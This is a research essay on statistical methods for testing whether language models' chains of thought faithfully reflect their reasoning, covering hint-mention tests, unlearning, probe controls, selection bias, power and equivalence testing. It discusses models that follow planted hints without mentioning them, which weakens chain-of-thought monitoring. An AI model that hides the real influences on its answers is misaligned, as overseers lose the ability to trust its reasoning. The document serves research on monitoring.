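Zaman and Srivastava also ran two other metrics on the chains that omitted the hint. The first replaced the whole chain with three dots and rated the chain faithful if the answer changed. On one set of science questions, it rated 47 of 65 chains faithful for Qwen3-32B with the black-squares hint, and 1 of 471 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with the metadata hint. The second trained the model to forget one step at a time and rated the chain faithful if forgetting any step changed the model's immediate answer. It rated 47 of 56 chains faithful for a small Llama model and none of 83 for a small Gemma model on the same questions and hint.

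These figures are weaker evidence than the mediation results. Replacement with dots is one of the metrics that often failed to beat a random baseline in the authors' own test on edited models. The forgetting metric sets a low bar because a chain counts as faithful if forgetting any single step changes the answer. Its procedure accepts training settings that change up to 5% of the model's answers to other questions. If forgetting a step changed 5% of answers by accident, a ten-step chain would have about a 40% chance of counting as faithful by accident.

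Researchers also cannot assume that a metric is sound because a related one passed a control. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do better on one of Lanham and colleagues' edits and then measured the other three. The others improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on another. If all four measured the same property, the gains should carry over far more reliably.

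Zaman and Srivastava finally argue that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. For one Gemma model, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts approached 90% when the hint was the professor's opinion, but hardly rose with more attempts when the hint was metadata. They conclude that much of the failure to mention hints reflects an incomplete account, and that if the mentions were occasional luck, the chance would have risen similarly for every kind of hint.

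But different starting rates can produce the same pattern. On one set of questions, this model mentioned the professor in 17% of the answers that followed the hint, and the metadata in 0.4%. If each attempt independently had those chances, 16 attempts would include at least one mention of the professor 95% of the time and of the metadata 7% of the time. The result doesn't distinguish an incomplete account from a model that is only occasionally faithful.

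### What the mention test still shows

Zaman and Srivastava call the mention test a useful measure of whether a model reports a known influence on its answer. A low mention rate is still a problem for a monitor that relies on the chain of thought to detect such influences.

The mediation results show that the words helped produce the answer, but this problem remains because those words could still misrepresent the model's reasons. The results do rule out concluding that the chain of thought had no effect just because it doesn't mention a hint. To support that conclusion, an experimenter has to edit the chain or swap it for another.

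### An edit too weak to change the text

A positive control also has to match the strength of the intervention. Suppose a researcher changes the first step of the library calculation from "a quarter of 240 is 60" to "a quarter of 240 is 61". A third of 61 is just over 20, so a model that relied completely on its text would still choose (A). Changing 60 to 180 would make it choose (B). An unchanged answer after the smaller edit doesn't show whether the model relies on its text, even if the larger edit has already shown that the model reads it.

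Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, encountered this problem when editing models' internal activity. The study concerns explanations given after an answer, not chains of thought, but the statistical problem is the same. A hint that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose it. Each model then had to explain its answer. Eftekharizadeh located a pattern of internal activity that encoded which option the hint had named, erased or replaced that pattern, and checked whether the explanation changed.

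The text hardly ever changed. For Qwen3-1.7B, the effect on the text was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 comparisons, and the proportion was higher in two larger models. The models always wrote the most likely next word, so an edit could lower a word's probability without changing the text. When no comparison in a group showed a change, the estimated effect and both ends of its 95% interval were zero.

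Such an interval looks perfectly precise only because resampling a list of zeros can produce nothing but zeros. Eftekharizadeh calls it "a resolution floor, not an equivalence statement". An equivalence test checks whether an effect lies inside a margin chosen beforehand as too small to matter. That requires a measure that would register an effect outside the margin, and nobody had shown that the text would.

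The probabilities of the next word gave a finer measure, scaled so that 1 is the change caused by naming a different option in the hint. Erasing the pattern in Qwen3-1.7B had an effect of 0.0000, with an interval from −0.0029 to 0.0030. This interval limits the edit's effect to about 0.3% of the effect of changing the hint. The result doesn't show that the explanation ignores the hint, because the edit covered only one position in one layer, and the model may use the hint elsewhere.

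Eftekharizadeh confirmed once that a deliberately large edit could change the text. This showed that the method worked mechanically, but not that the much weaker edits in the experiment could have had a visible effect. Eftekharizadeh did not raise the strength until the text changed, because that would have been a search for a positive result. Researchers could avoid both problems by fixing a series of strengths in advance and reporting how often the text changes at each, both for the edits being tested and for edits of the same size in unrelated directions.

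The comparison with unrelated edits also matters for positive results. Erasing the pattern had its largest effect, 0.0028, in Llama-3.2-3B. When Eftekharizadeh repeated the procedure with scrambled hint labels, the resulting edit reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, although it carried no information about which option the hint had named.

### How well constructed cases represent ordinary reasoning

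A test can work on constructed cases and still fail on ordinary reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on constructed cases and then applied them to the chains that experts had labelled. To construct one kind of case, they told a model the correct answer and asked it to write a convincing justification. The probes could distinguish these justifications from genuine solutions in all seven models tested, but the same probes did no better than chance on the expert-labelled chains.

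Probes trained on the unmentioned hints did somewhat better. In Llama, their average AUROC on incorrect answers was 0.616, significantly above chance. In Qwen, probes trained on the same kind of mathematics questions scored 0.484. Thus, the construction that was easiest to detect predicted the expert labels least well. These samples are small, and the comparison treats the expert labels as correct, so a probe that detected real unfaithfulness the experts had missed would also appear to fail.

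The hints are unusually obvious causes, because each is a single sentence that names an option and that researchers can add or remove at will. As Eftekharizadeh points out, a bias that a model acquired in training may be weaker, more widely spread through its internal activity, and not tied to any sentence. A test that detects the teacher's remark might miss a general preference for the longest option.

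Failing a control is therefore more informative than passing one. If a test can't detect an obvious, planted cause, there is little reason to trust its null result for a subtle one. This holds only if the control involves the property the test is meant to measure. Step removal agreed poorly with faithfulness labels, but it may still be a reasonable measure of reliance. A fair control for reliance would be a task that the model can answer only by using its written reasoning.

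More realistic controls would vary the strength of the planted cause, from a teacher who is certain of the answer to one who vaguely remembers it. They would also match the difficulty of the questions in the faithful and unfaithful cases. With 60 controls at each strength, researchers could estimate the share that the test detects to within about 13 percentage points. They could then say how weak an influence would have to be for the test to miss it and so produce a null result.

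## A null result in a small pilot that became an effect in a larger sample

A test that can detect an effect in principle may still miss it if it covers too few questions. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Yueer Pan and Yuexi Pan measured the effect of scoring only some of the questions, as several faithfulness studies do. In a pilot on 100 problems, they estimated the effect at 8.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +19.1. The interval includes zero, so by the usual convention the result was null. On 1,000 problems, the estimate was 7.4 points, with an interval from 4.3 to 10.4.

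### Scoring only the correct answers

Researchers sometimes test a model's reasoning only on questions it answered correctly. Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and found examples of this restriction, including one in an analysis of shortcuts on Putnam mathematics competition problems. They then measured how much the restriction changes a score.

They used arithmetic problems for which a program can calculate the right answer to any edited version. In the library question, the edited version might state that a quarter of 240 is 180, so the right answer becomes 60. A model complies with the edit if it gives the new answer. The models were given the original and edited versions as separate problems, so nobody edited a model's own chain of thought. Complying therefore means solving a second problem correctly, which is a doubtful measure of faithfulness because a model that makes an arithmetic error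 fails even if its text records the error accurately. The statistical argument doesn't depend on whether compliance is a good measure of faithfulness.

The main run used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with the edit | 299 | 208 | 507 |
| Did not comply | 216 | 277 | 493 |
| All | 515 | 485 | 1,000 |

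Compliance was 50.7% on all the problems and 58.1% on the 515 that the model had answered correctly, a selection gap of 7.4 points.

To derive a formula for the gap, let A be 1 if the model complies on a problem and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if its original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. E stands for the average over all problems, so E[C] is the accuracy, P(C = 1). The product AC is 1 only when the model both answers correctly and complies, so compliance among correct answers is E[AC]/E[C]. Therefore

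gap = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive when correct answers and compliance tend to occur on the same problems. GLM-5.3 answered correctly and complied on 29.9% of the problems. If the two were unrelated, the expected share would be 50.7% of 51.5%, or 26.1%. The covariance is the difference, 3.8 points, and dividing it by 0.515 gives 7.4 points.

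The formula holds for any data, so the gap alone doesn't explain why correct answers and compliance occur together. One likely reason is that correct answers come disproportionately from easier problems, where compliance is also higher. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 43% of GLM-5.3's gap (interval 27% to 69%), and the rest is unexplained. Pan and Pan's simple model of shortcut use predicted a gap of 47.7 points for GLM-5.3, more than six times the observed gap.

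Counting only correct answers could lower the score on other measures. When Angdembay and colleagues removed reasoning steps, the answer's probability changed least for correct answers whose reasoning the experts considered faithful, so this filter would probably make those models appear to rely less on their written reasoning.

### A gap of zero at perfect accuracy

If every answer is correct, the filter removes nothing. C is always 1, so E[AC] equals E[A] and the gap is zero, whatever the model does with its reasoning. Pan and Pan ran two models that answered every scored problem correctly, 20 for one and 17 for the other. They treat the resulting zeros as checks on the calculation, not as evidence.

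Accuracy just below 100% creates nearly the same problem. The formula can also be written as

gap = (share of wrong answers) × (compliance on correct answers − compliance on wrong answers)

The gap therefore can't exceed the share of wrong answers. GLM-5.3 answered 99.5% of 200 logic-circuit problems correctly, so the gap could be at most half a percentage point. Longer circuits did not help, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered ten out of ten problems correctly even with 300 logic gates in a row.

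The table applies this second form to the four models with room for a gap.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Compliance, correct answers | Compliance, wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 58.1% | 42.9% | 7.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 58.6% | 47.1% | 6.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 57.9% | 50.7% | 2.4 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 45.6% | 38.1% | 1.6 points |

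GLM-5.3's gap is nearly five times GLM-5.2's, but the difference in compliance between correct and wrong answers is only twice as large for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2. Much of the difference between the two gaps arises because GLM-5.2 has fewer wrong answers for the filter to remove.

### Keeping questions answered alike with and without reasoning

Another filter keeps a question only if the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, whether or not that answer is right. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, use it for the forgetting metric described in the previous section, which compares answers given without a chain of thought. They argue that one can confidently claim the model used the same reasoning both times only when the two answers agree. But agreement doesn't establish that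 the reasoning was the same, since a model may recall an answer when asked directly and calculate the same answer when it writes out a chain of thought.

The filter suits a test in which the model never sees its own chain of thought. But Tutek and colleagues also applied it to inserted mistakes, where it probably favours a null result. The filter drops every question on which having the chain of thought changed the answer. If a researcher tested the effect of removing whole chains of thought, the filtered score would therefore be zero by construction. The bias is less certain for inserted mistakes, but a model whose answer depended on having the chain of thought is more likely to follow a mistake in it than one that would have given the same answer without it.

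The published percentages for 230 ARC Challenge questions show how large this bias could be. They imply that the filter kept 192 questions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 177 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The last column gives the lower limit, if none of the dropped questions had counted as faithful, and the upper limit, if all of them had.

| Model and test | Rated faithful, among questions kept | Possible range over all 230 |
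|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, inserted mistakes | 31 of 192 (16%) | 13% to 30% |
| Llama 8B, forgetting | 76 of 192 (40%) | 33% to 50% |
| Llama 3B, inserted mistakes | 55 of 177 (31%) | 24% to 47% |
| Llama 3B, forgetting | 114 of 177 (64%) | 50% to 73% |

For the larger Llama model, the filter could have hidden almost half of the effect of inserted mistakes. But it can't explain why the forgetting test found more faithful chains than the inserted-mistakes test, because the two tests' ranges don't overlap for either Llama model. The ranges do overlap for a Mistral model on the same questions, so which test found more faithful chains there could depend on the filter.

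Even without a filter, an unchanged answer after forgetting has three possible causes, according to Tutek and colleagues: the training failed to erase the reasoning the model used, the model had another valid route to the answer, or the chain of thought was unfaithful. They therefore treat their score as a lower limit on faithfulness. The more thoroughly the training erased the steps, the more chains counted as faithful, with a correlation of about 0.93, so some null results may come from weak forgetting.

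The filter also limits the evidence that Zaman and Srivastava drew from this metric. They applied the metric to chains of thought that followed a hint without mentioning it, but could use only questions on which the model chose the hinted option even without a chain of thought. This excluded the cases most relevant to their argument, in which the hint affected the answer only through the written reasoning.

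*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) uses the same rule, but the rule probably affects its measure in the opposite direction. The study looks for internal features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. It removes these shared features from the direct run and records how far the answer's probability falls, counting a larger fall as greater faithfulness. It keeps only matching answers so as not to confuse the accuracy gained from a chain of thought with the chain's faithfulness.

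If both runs end in (A), they are likely to share features that represent (A), and removing those features will lower the probability of (A). Runs that end in different answers may share fewer of the features that support either answer, in which case the filter would favour a positive result. Researchers who use such a filter should report how many questions it dropped and, where the test can also run on those questions, give the score with and without them.

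### The smallest effect a study can detect

The pilot on GLM-5.3 failed to reach significance because it was small. Its interval extended 10.3 points on either side of the estimate, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so the standard error was about 5.3 points. From this figure a researcher can calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study would detect with 80% power:

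minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × σ / √n

Here n is the number of questions, and σ is the standard deviation, which describes how much the measured quantity varies between questions. The standard error is σ/√n. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all studies would miss this threshold by chance. If the effect were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of studies would reach the threshold, so the factor is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8.

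The table uses the pilot's standard deviation, about 53 points, and supposes that the true gap is 7.4 points.

| Problems | Standard error | Minimum detectable gap | Chance of detecting a 7.4-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 points | 14.7 points | 29% |
| 300 | 3.0 points | 8.5 points | 68% |
| 1,000 | 1.7 points | 4.7 points | 99% |

With 100 problems, a null result was more likely than not. Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many problems, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

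Pan and Pan enlarged the sample to 1,000 problems for GLM-5.3, which had the largest pilot gap, but kept it at 100 for GLM-5.2, which had a pilot gap of 1.6 points. GLM-5.2's interval runs from −3.4 to +6.6, so its null result is compatible with a gap almost as large as the one found in GLM-5.3. The evidence for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also weak. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no true gap, was 0.046. If the true gap is the 6.0 points observed, repeating the test on another 300 problems would have only about an even chance of reaching significance. The combined result is stronger, because the test that pools all four models remains significant when GLM-5.3 is excluded (p = 0.025).

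The same paper contains a much weaker null result about shortcuts. The test problems included a suggested answer, which was sometimes wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash complied on 112 of 208 problems where the suggestion was right and 46 of 83 where it was wrong, a difference of −1.6 points. The standard error of that difference is about 6.5 points, so the comparison had 80% power only for differences of 18 points or more. A larger sample might not rule out shortcuts, because a model that copied the suggestion in both groups could also produce similar rates. The paper's separate search for shortcuts found none in neutrally worded prompts. However, it couldn't detect a model that silently copied a correct suggestion, and 72% of the suggestions were correct.

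### Power computed from the observed effect

Pan and Pan report that the pilot had 25% power, which they calculated by assuming that the true gap was the 8.8 points they had observed. Power calculated this way only restates the p-value, because both depend only on the estimate divided by its standard error. It therefore adds no information about the quality of the study.

| p-value | Power if the observed effect is the true one |
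|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.001 | 91% |

A nonsignificant result therefore always has an observed power of about 50% or less, so citing low observed power to explain the null result adds no information. Higher observed power doesn't strengthen a null result either, because among nonsignificant results it goes with a smaller p-value, which is stronger evidence of an effect.

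The pilot's interval implies a p-value of about 0.09 and an observed power of 39%, whereas Pan and Pan obtained 25% by simulation. The 39% relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for a sample this small, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns. Neither figure measures how likely the pilot was to detect a gap large enough to matter.

A pilot is more useful for planning if the researcher takes only the standard deviation from it and decides separately what size of effect would matter. Suppose a gap of 5 points would be enough to change how people compare models. With a standard deviation of 53 points, detecting that gap with 80% power takes about 870 problems. Planning around the pilot's observed effect is less reliable because that effect is uncertain. Pan and Pan projected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pilot gap of 3.8 points that they would need about 1,800 problems. The estimated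 gap with 300 problems was 6.0 points, which would imply needing less than half the projected number.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates how many questions a study needs to detect a chosen difference with a chosen power. It can also simulate cases in which two models tend to fail the same questions. The library corrects for multiple comparisons. Studies that test many hints or models need this correction, but it lowers power. With ten comparisons, one of the library's methods requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.005. This raises the factor of 2.8 to about 3.65 for that comparison, which increases the minimum detectable effect by 30%.

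### Showing that a difference is small

A researcher who wants to claim that an edit makes no important difference needs an equivalence test, with the margin fixed in advance. With a 5-point margin, the researcher must show in two separate tests that the true difference is above −5 points and that it is below +5. If each test uses the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5.

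Suppose a researcher paraphrases a model's reasoning and compares its accuracy on the same questions before and after. Each question scores +1 if the paraphrase turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. If 3% of answers change in each direction, the true average is zero. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 0.06, because 6% of the squared scores are 1 and the rest are 0. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, the study needs

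n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.06 / margin²

The first number sets the 5% level for each one-sided test. The second gives a 10% chance of failure at each end of the margin, or 20% in total. A 5-point margin requires about 206 questions and a 2-point margin about 1,285.

The calculation pairs the model's two answers to each question, as Miller recommends whenever two models take the same test. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time in both conditions, and the researcher compares only the two averages, as though they came from different questions. The variance is then 0.32, and the 5-point margin requires about 1,100 questions instead of 206.

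The requirement also grows with the number of answers that change.

| Answers that change, half in each direction | Questions for a 5-point margin | Questions for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 206 | about 1,285 |
| 20% | about 690 | about 4,280 |
| 60% | about 2,060 | about 12,850 |

Suppose the paraphrase makes seven right answers wrong and five wrong answers right on 206 questions. Accuracy falls by 1.0 point, with a 90% interval from −3.7 to +1.8. That interval lies inside a 5-point margin but not a 2-point one, so the researcher can say that the paraphrase changes accuracy by less than 5 points but can't rule out a change of more than 2.

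Twelve answers changed, so this result doesn't show that the answers are the same. Changes in opposite directions cancel in the average, and in the last row of the table 60% of answers change while accuracy stays the same. A study of reliance therefore also has to report the share of answers that changed and compare it with the share that changes when the model answers again without any edit. If 1% of answers change on a second attempt and 6% change after a paraphrase, the paraphrase affects the answers even though accuracy stays the same.

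*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs its test on two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists, and sets its equivalence margins in advance.

An equivalence test is informative only if its margin is smaller than the largest effect the measure could register. On the logic circuits, GLM-5.3's selection gap could be at most half a point, so it would fall inside a 1-point margin whether or not correct answers and compliance were associated.

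Significance and equivalence tests on the same data can both succeed or both fail. GLM-5.2's gap has a 90% interval from about −2.6 to +5.8 points. It is neither significantly different from zero nor equivalent to zero within 5 points, so the result is inconclusive. GLM-5.3's gap on 1,000 problems has a 90% interval from about 4.8 to 9.9 points. If Pan and Pan had chosen a 10-point margin beforehand, they could have concluded that the gap was real but too small to matter by that standard.

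### Repeated answers and related questions

The formulas above assume that each question contributes one independent result. Faithfulness studies often ask for several answers to each question, which reduces one source of noise but not another. Miller separates the variance of an average score into these two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + variance within a question / K) / n

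K is the number of answers per question. The variance between questions comes from which questions are in the test, so more answers to the same questions don't reduce it. In Miller's example, the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. The table applies this to 100 questions.

| Answers per question | True standard error | Standard error if all answers count as independent |
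|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 4.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 4 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 2.9 points | 0.5 points |

With 100 answers per question, the mistaken analysis would give a minimum detectable difference from a fixed benchmark of 1.4 points, when the true figure is about 8 points. The simplest correction is to average the answers to each question, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. Once K is large enough to make the second part of the variance small, only adding questions improves precision noticeably.

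Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it gives its most likely answer, doesn't avoid the problem. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, this removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. A question the model would answer correctly 55% of the time now counts as correct, and one it would answer correctly 45% of the time counts as wrong. The total variance is no smaller than with a single answer at the normal temperature. Reading the probability of the answer directly removes the variance within questions without this rounding. That is possible when the model has to answer immediately after a fixed chain of thought, as in the multilingual study by Resck and colleagues, but not when it writes new reasoning after an edit.

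Different questions can also be related, for example because they translate the same original. Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller gives a standard error that allows for them:

(clustered standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, n is the total number of answers, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers i and j in the same cluster. If answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the answers are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

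One test presents 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each. Accounting for clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the test's 2,500 questions were about as informative as 700 independent ones. In a faithfulness test, the clusters might be the six hints attached to one question or several edits to one chain of thought. A researcher comparing two conditions should first calculate the difference on each question and then cluster the differences, because pairing and clustering correct for separate problems.

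Typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small, according to Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. At the midpoint of that range, the true standard error is twice the reported one, which doubles the minimum detectable effect. A study planned using the reported standard error would need four times as many independent questions to reach its intended power.
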